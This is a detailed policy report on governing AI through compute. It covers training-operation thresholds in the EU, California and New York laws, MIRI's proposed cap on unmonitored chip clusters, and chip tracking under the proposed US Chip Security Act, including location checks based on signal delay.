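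### Training thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same threshold into law. The EU had already set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
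|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents; companies with over $500 million in revenue also publish a safety framework | in force since January 2026 |
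| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, for companies with over $500 million in revenue | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws forbids training a large model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the EU Act only presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but can then argue that its model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as the number of users.

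The laws differ in what they count. The EU Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained a model with 8-bit integers could argue that it had done almost none. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend the broader word "operations". All three laws treat a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one.

Heim and Koessler also advise counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. When they wrote, later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and at most 14% in any large model that they knew of. But in 2025 xAI indicated that it had spent about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so counting only the first stage would have left out about half the total. The EU Act and SB 53 include later training.

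### Faster chips and a fixed number of operations

Training a given model on a given amount of text takes the same number of operations on any chip. A faster chip therefore doesn't change which models cross a threshold, but it does change how many chips a developer needs to get there. In 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation, doing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) takes

10²⁶ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 H100s.

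The table repeats the calculation for other chips and number formats.

| Chips needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 58,800 | 31,100 | 16,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 32,500 | 16,200 | – |
| Google TPU v7 | 13,900 | 7,000 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8,000 | 1,840 | 920 |

The 8,000 Rubins needed with 16-bit arithmetic would fill about 112 racks and draw about 20 MW, by Nvidia's figures. Reaching the EU's threshold takes a tenth as many chips, which would fill about 11 racks, or fewer than three with 8-bit arithmetic. The columns for shorter formats are optimistic, because Rubin's memory and links have improved less than its short-format arithmetic, which makes 40% utilisation harder to reach. Parts of a training run also still need more than 4 bits.

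Heim and Koessler assume that renting an H100 costs $1.80 an hour. At that price, performing 10²⁶ operations by renting 32,500 of them for 90 days costs about $126 million, and reaching the EU's threshold costs about $13 million. If speed per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the cost of 10²⁶ operations will fall to about $34 million in five years.

### A cap on unmonitored chips

The most detailed proposal for a hardware limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligent AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

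The draft combines both kinds of limit. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10²³ operations. These limits are far stricter than those in the laws above. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft's maximum.

The hardware limit would apply to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. These clusters would remain legal only at declared sites under continuous monitoring. Countries would have 120 days to find and register the clusters. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task.

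The draft sets the cap at 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This equals 253,184 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export rules use. The draft also limits memory to 1,280 GB, to make it harder to spread secret training over many small clusters. The table shows how many chips of each kind stay within each limit.

| Most chips allowed | By 16-bit speed | By TPP | By memory |
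|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H20 | 106 | 106 | 13 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 28 | 28 | 8 |
| Google TPU v7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The cap equals about 6.9 TPU v7s, so a seventh chip would slightly exceed it. For the H20, which Nvidia built with slow arithmetic and plenty of memory, the memory limit is about eight times as strict as the others.

Rubin is the difficult case, because its unusually fast 8-bit arithmetic makes it count as 8.8 H100-equivalents by TPP but only 4.0 by 16-bit speed. The draft's definition of an H100-equivalent allows either measure, but its definition of a cluster refers to the sum of the chips' TPP. That suggests the stricter reading, which allows one Rubin instead of three.

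The choice matters because the cap is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Three Rubins would reach 10²⁴ in about 14 months under the same assumptions, and in 7 months with 4-bit numbers. One Rubin would take 3.6 years with 8-bit numbers and 1.8 years with 4-bit numbers. Measuring the cap in TPP therefore roughly preserves the intended delay, while measuring it in 16-bit speed does not.

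The draft has a rule for counting training operations that the three laws lack. A developer has to use the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Switching to numbers with fewer bits therefore can't lower the count, and 32-bit operations presumably count double.

The revoked US order required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, without specifying a number format. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only 2,860 Rubins at 4 bits.

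#### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, since smaller clusters are harder to find. They think a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy to locate, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to. They call their numbers guesses and say the limit might have to fall to 8.

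There is already a reason to lower the chip limit. In about 73 days, someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could break the draft's limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models.

As chips get faster, a fixed cap will also start to apply to single devices. A chip with 1.8 times Rubin's TPP would exceed the cap on its own. Chips would reach that level in about two years at the long-term growth rate of 36% a year, or in about one year at the pace of Nvidia's last two generations. The four-die Rubin Ultra, as Nvidia first announced it, would already have exceeded the cap. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 6,700, so at 36% a year its successors would take almost 12 years to reach the cap.

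### Who gains from cheaper computing

Faster chips let smaller developers do what only the largest could do before, but they help the largest developers too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. Money buys operations at a rate that depends on hardware, and operations produce performance at a rate that depends on algorithms:

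performance = *f*ₐ( *f*ₕ( investment ) )

Here *f*ₕ stands for the hardware and *f*ₐ for the algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training a program to classify images from a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

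Suppose speed per dollar improves by 30% a year and better algorithms cut the operations needed to a third each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. Together, these would divide the cost of training by about 3.9 every year. A company with $50 million could afford a capability that costs $1 billion today in 2.2 years, and a laboratory with $500,000 could afford it in 5.6 years. But by the time the company reaches that capability, a developer with $1 billion could do what would have cost $20 billion at the start.

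Large developers should therefore reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread. Their lead may be bigger than the model implies because they have also raised their spending faster than everyone else. Pilz and colleagues mention custom chips as another advantage, since companies such as Google and Amazon probably get their own hardware earlier and for less money than outside customers do. Google makes a profit on the TPUs it rents to others, which is consistent with the lower cost.

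The lead shrinks in tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power barely improves the results. Others can also obtain a model's capabilities without training it themselves, if its developer publishes the parameters or someone steals them.

As hardware gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a training threshold, but better algorithms let them reach the same capability while staying below it. If the operations needed fall threefold a year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ about two years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, the same tenfold drop would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

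The same progress would weaken MIRI's cap. To keep limiting the same capabilities, the cap would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to less than two in two years. After about 2.6 years, it would be down to the speed of a single gaming card, since those cards are also getting faster. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumers' computers undesirable and perhaps impossible, so their draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. That ban is probably the most controversial part of the proposal, but the hardware limit would not last long without it.

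### How many models will cross each threshold

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed 10²⁶ training operations. Its median scenario assumes that past trends continue. In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest computing clusters levels off at about $30 billion, and in the aggressive one it reaches about $1 trillion by 2030.

| Models above 10²⁶ operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
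|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The first model over this threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. In the median projection, over 100 models exceed 10²⁷ operations by 2030. The first models above 10²⁸ are projected to appear in 2028 in the median scenario, 2027 in the aggressive one and 2029 in the conservative one.

These figures cover only publicly known, notable models and count versions built on the same pre-training as one model. A regulator that treated each version separately would have more to review. The choice of scenario matters more than the speed of chips. Epoch AI's uncertainty about spending on the largest cluster spans a factor of about 300 by 2030, compared with a factor of 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and the length of training runs.

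The EU's lower threshold already applies to many more models. Epoch AI had identified over 30 by June 2025, often without disclosure from the developer. It looks for models that score at least as well as ones known to have taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train, then estimates their training compute. This method should work worse as algorithms improve, because a high score becomes weaker evidence of a large training run.

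Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

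### The dispute over training thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the number of training operations is a poor guide to risk. No government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

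These comparisons mostly set newer small models against older large ones, so they weaken the case for a compute threshold less than they seem to. They show that a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms and data improve, but not that a developer today can get an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. Heim and Koessler make this distinction when they call the measure hard to evade. With a given method, less training generally means a weaker model.

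Hooker's examples of loopholes are more troubling. It is often unclear whether a model's total should include operations used to train other models that work with it, or a larger model whose answers served as its training data. The 2023 US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, which a developer could have avoided by keeping such data below half of the total. At least one biological model exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

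Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but these relationships are loose. They defend a compute threshold as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. For that purpose, compute has advantages that better measures of risk lack. Developers can calculate it before training starts, cloud providers can help check the figure without seeing the model, and a threshold mostly exempts companies that could not afford the extra work.

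Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should happen once a model exceeds the limit. A false alarm under the EU Act means some tests and paperwork for the developer, who can contest the result. Under MIRI's draft, a false alarm would prevent a useful model from being built. Heim and Koessler oppose using compute alone to make the final decision about a model's safety measures, so their defence of compute limits supports the existing laws much more than a ban. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but say that nobody can reliably predict them before training. They think the danger justifies a crude limit set low.

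Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a relative one that selects the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep the regulator's workload predictable. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would qualify, and a dangerous model would escape review if enough others ranked above it. A threshold that rises with the leading models has a similar weakness, because it stops covering older capabilities just as more developers gain them.

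Heim and Koessler expect thresholds to need updating but don't think it's obvious whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, while evidence that existing models are harmless, or many small companies exceeding the threshold, would be a reason to raise them. For the EU, the case for raising the threshold seems stronger, because the Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is no longer close to that level.

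### Capability bought at inference

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by having it reason at length or try many answers and pick the best. Hooker cites an estimate that some such techniques, together with other improvements after pre-training, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected these gains to remain too small to let a model skip several generations. That expectation is now the weakest part of their case, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September and such models have since become standard.

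*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. Any given technique for using extra inference eventually stops helping, and a model of GPT-4's level might make poor use of 100,000 times as much computing power. But one set of published results shows gains continuing over a 10,000-fold increase.

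A training threshold would miss this. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times as much work takes 10 million tokens, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 could do that in about an hour at 40% utilisation if it ran many attempts in parallel. The extra work on one question is less than a millionth of the training total, so adding it to the count would still leave the model below the threshold.

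Regulators could also count all the operations a model uses after release, but the total would then depend on how popular the model was and how each customer used it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a second, lower training threshold instead, but still regards inference as a big challenge for this kind of rule.

A limit on chips covers inference as well as training, since both need hardware. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s could answer about 390 of these very demanding questions a day. MIRI's cap would keep anyone from secretly offering such a service to millions of people but would leave plenty of capacity for a small group with one dangerous project. Scher and colleagues focus on preventing the training of dangerous models, because controlling their use afterwards would require much more intrusive measures.

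## Tracking AI chips and verifying their use

Limits on chips and training runs work only if someone can check compliance. Training thresholds rely mostly on developers' own figures, and export rules rely on what sellers know about their customers. Several proposals call for checking the hardware instead, by recording where each chip goes or building the check into the chip.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for why tracking AI chips and verifying their use could work. It compares computing power with the other inputs to AI, and with the finished model, on four properties.

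| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | high | low | low | medium | low |
| Easy to withhold | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Easy to measure | high | medium | medium | low | low |
| Few suppliers | high | low | medium | medium | high |

When the paper was written, the H100 was Nvidia's leading chip and the company had over 90% of the data-centre GPU market. Faster chips and more varied designs have since affected each of the four properties differently.

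### How the four properties have held up

Large groups of chips are easy to detect because they need a lot of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 MW existed in 2023. The biggest AI sites have since become more conspicuous. Colossus 2, for example, has a capacity of about 946 MW. But a given amount of computation now needs a smaller site. Doing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 46 MW of H100s, not counting cooling. With Rubins it would take about 20 MW including cooling, or less than 5 MW if the developer could use 8-bit numbers throughout.

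Varied chips also make it harder to judge a site's computing power from its size in megawatts. A megawatt supports about 480 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger data centre, but about 3,500 in a data centre filled with Rubin chips. An analyst who guessed the wrong chip could be off by a factor of seven.

Computing power is easy to withhold because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. This applies to TPUs as well as GPUs. However, governments usually keep chips from a developer by restricting the seller, and a company that designs its own chips has no supplier to restrict except the factory that makes them. Faster chips also weaken control over models whose parameters are public, because fewer chips are needed to run them. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits needs 13 H100s to hold it in memory, but only four Rubins.

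Faster and more varied chips have complicated measurement more than any other part of tracking and verification. A chip count gives an upper limit on how much computing a developer could have done. At 16 bits, about 13,000 H100s running at peak speed for 90 days would just reach 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector who finds fewer can rule out a 16-bit run of that size in that time. Reaching the same total would take about 3,200 Rubin chips at 16 bits, or 370 at 4 bits. An inspector who can't tell which number format a developer used has to assume the fastest one, and would then suspect many sites that never came near 10²⁶ operations. Comparing different designs is harder still, because peak arithmetic speed can reveal little about a chip's use, as the H20 and Groq's chips show.

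The number of serious chip designers has clearly grown, and now includes OpenAI and Microsoft, but manufacturing remains concentrated. Nvidia's share of the computing power sold in late 2025 was about 61%, though that figure includes custom chips, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 90%. Nearly all the designers outside China still rely on TSMC and the same three memory makers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

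As more companies design their own AI chips, a reporting rule for designers has to cover more companies every year. Requiring chip factories to report instead would still cover almost every designer outside China, but no American rule can oblige Huawei's Chinese factories to report anything.

### A register of chips

Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal for an international registry of AI chips. In its simplest form, the factory would record each chip when it leaves the packaging line, and each owner would report when it sells, moves or scraps the chip. Inspectors could then compare the registry with the chips they find at a site.

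The five largest designers sold about 2.7 million chips in the third quarter of 2025, so a worldwide registry would need roughly 11 million new entries a year, and more as sales grow. Faster chips keep the number down, since one Rubin has the 8-bit speed of almost nine H100s. The registry would need a rule for whether to count dies or packages, since Nvidia has counted both ways. It would also need to record each chip's model, because otherwise a Trainium2 would count the same as a Rubin.

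No international registry exists. The nearest thing to one is an optional clause in an American bill.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act because restricted chips keep reaching China. In September, C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit trade, traced some of these chips through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also examined who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls on chips, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

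Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, goes through the committee's version, which has these main terms:

- Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country.
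- Commerce chooses the mechanism. The options include periodic audits at the customer's site and location checks that use signals from the chip.
- Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule that requires reports to BIS whenever a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or shows signs of tampering. The rule has to allow reasonable time for checks and repairs.
- Commerce has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and then up to two more to require them, if it wants to.
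- Commerce may keep a record of the location and user of every covered chip.

The bill as introduced gave Commerce only 180 days for the basic requirement, and Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadline. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. Since Commerce picks the mechanism, the Act could result in anything from an annual visit by an auditor to an automatic hourly check.

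The 2025 text on the House Select Committee on China's website defines covered chips by their export-control class, so the requirement would apply to Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and any start-up's chip that is fast enough.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. On 9 December, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) confirmed that the text includes the Act and reported that the bill still needed final votes in both chambers. Negotiators may have changed some of the committee's terms. If they kept the deadlines and the bill passes in December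 2026, the basic requirement is due by December 2027 and the stronger mechanisms could come as late as December 2030.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million through 2031, about the black-market price of four racks of Nvidia's B300 chips. The estimate doesn't include what chipmakers and their customers would spend.

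### Measuring distance by delay

A location check by signal delay resembles timing an echo. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip combines it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back an answer that only that chip could produce. The landmark measures how long the reply takes.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the answer takes *t* milliseconds to come back and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* can be at most

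*d* = *v* *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. A cautious regulator would use the full speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, because no signal can exceed it.

| Time for the answer (ms) | Farthest distance through fibre (km) | Farthest distance at the speed of light (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 450 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

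Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 450 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in China.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delays. A chip that takes 25 milliseconds to answer might be in Hainan or in a Singapore data centre with a congested connection. The check can confirm that a chip is close to a landmark but can't prove that it is somewhere else. This is also why the method is hard to cheat. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends using delay rather than GPS, which is much more precise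 but easier to falsify.

Precision depends on how close the landmarks are and how steady the delays are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back. That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, though a data centre close to the Chinese border would need a landmark nearby.

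Delay checks suit export rules, which depend on what country a chip is in. They are too imprecise to enforce MIRI's draft treaty, which caps unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s, because a location accurate to 32 km can't show whether 17 H100s are in one room or spread across a city.

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET compared the available methods and preferred delay checks backed up by a small number of physical inspections. Delay checks are cheaper and scale better as the number of chips grows, while inspectors can find out why a chip failed to respond. CSET concluded that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial", and that the system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it also found significant shortcomings, which it thinks have been neglected in the debate.

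False alarms could be a problem. If a million exported chips had to answer a daily check and one in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, BIS or the chipmakers would have 1,000 cases a day to sort out. Many would probably come from the same few sites and so be easier to resolve. Still, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and the $12 million estimate doesn't suggest a large new staff.

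### What varied hardware changes

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, but gave no start date. The software tracks GPU locations using data from the server and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the roughly 7 million H100-generation and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

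Other chipmakers can't use Nvidia's tool. The landmarks can be the same for everyone, but the secret key and the response software are specific to the chip, so each maker has to build its own and protect it against tampering. If a secure mechanism cost an illustrative $10 million to develop, it would add less than $2 to each of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, but $1,000 to each chip from a start-up that made 10,000. The requirement would therefore favour large makers unless small ones could license a common design.

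CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, so that the industry can test them, and having BIS require the best ones later. It also wants a certified third party to run the landmark servers, because a chipmaker that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest. Both recommendations make more sense as the number of chip designers grows, because BIS could closely examine one dominant maker's system but would need a common test for ten.

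The Chip Security Act would not apply to companies that use their own chips in the United States. When Google installs a TPU in one of its American data centres, for example, it neither sells nor exports anything. The Act would help officials enforce export rules, but because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, it would give them little information about whether a domestic developer has crossed a training threshold. A registry that started at the factory would include these chips, because Google and Amazon also rely on TSMC to make them.

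The third gap is chips already in use. The Act's requirement begins when a chip is exported or transferred, so it would not cover chips that companies have already installed or that smugglers have taken to China. Checks could be added to some of these chips later. IAPS found that software-only checks looked feasible and relatively cheap, and Fleet Intelligence already runs on chips in use, though only with the owner's cooperation.

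Fast growth makes this gap less serious over time. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before the deadline would make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But those chips would stay just as powerful, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would need only a tiny fraction of them.

### Chips that report or limit their use

A chip's location doesn't show what it is calculating. Sastry and colleagues describe several further mechanisms but disagree about which, if any, would be desirable. Some are close to use, and others still need basic research.

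The mildest option is workload monitoring that protects privacy. The chip or the cloud company would produce a signed record of how much computation a customer did, and perhaps whether it was training or inference, without revealing the model or the data. This record could replace developers' own figures when applying training thresholds. But reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of its training generating text, as it does when serving users. Each kind of chip also leaves different traces, so a method that recognises training on GPUs might have to be redeveloped for TPUs.

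Another idea is to physically limit the links between chips. Chips in a small group could exchange data with each other at full speed, but only slowly with chips outside the group, so that nobody could combine many groups to train a very large model. The 2022 export rule included a weak version of this limit, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on chips with slower links.

New hardware has made it much harder to define a small group of chips. A standard H100 server links eight GPUs, while a Rubin rack links 72 that together have the 8-bit speed of about 630 H100s. Google directly links up to 9,600 of its training TPUs. A limit on connections leaving the rack would still allow Nvidia's customers a powerful machine but would make Google's design unworkable.

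Stronger proposals would give outsiders some control over the chips. A chip might need a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically, or a very large training run might start only after several parties had approved it. Such a system could enforce a rule directly instead of just detecting violations. Errors in it would also be the most dangerous, since a stolen key or a software fault could stop chips that hospitals or banks depend on.

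Specialisation could sometimes make verification easier. Taalas's chip has one model's parameters wired into it, so inspectors would not need to check whether it was being used to train new large models. This matters little today because nearly all the world's AI computing power is in programmable chips.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet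 Intelligence two weeks later is better evidence that some form of location check is practical, at least for Nvidia's chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also presents checks that could be in place in about a year, which is how long the Act allows.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale and that location means little on its own. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. The argument about scale is weak, because automatic checks make large numbers of chips manageable. But the article is right that location doesn't show who is using a chip. Location checks therefore can't replace the remote-access rule, which covers who uses a chip over the internet and depends on cloud companies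 knowing their customers.

Critics also worry about surveillance, and some compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that location checks don't decrypt anything. It says companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

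The comparison with the Clipper Chip seems wrong for a check that reveals only a chip's location. But the claim that companies would keep the data holds only if Commerce does not use its powers under the bill. PolicyRisk notes that the bill would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's current location and user, and make licence holders supply the information. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The record is therefore the bill's most useful feature for broader AI governance, but it would also give the government the most information about companies' customers.

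CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology with such controls built in. Buyers have few alternatives for now, since Huawei can't make enough chips even for China, but they may have more by the time Commerce could require stronger mechanisms. The risk to trust also depends on what the mechanism can do. Any foreign government would have good reason to buy elsewhere if someone could switch off its chips from abroad. Chips that answer a timing signal carry less risk because they give an attacker little to exploit beyond their location.
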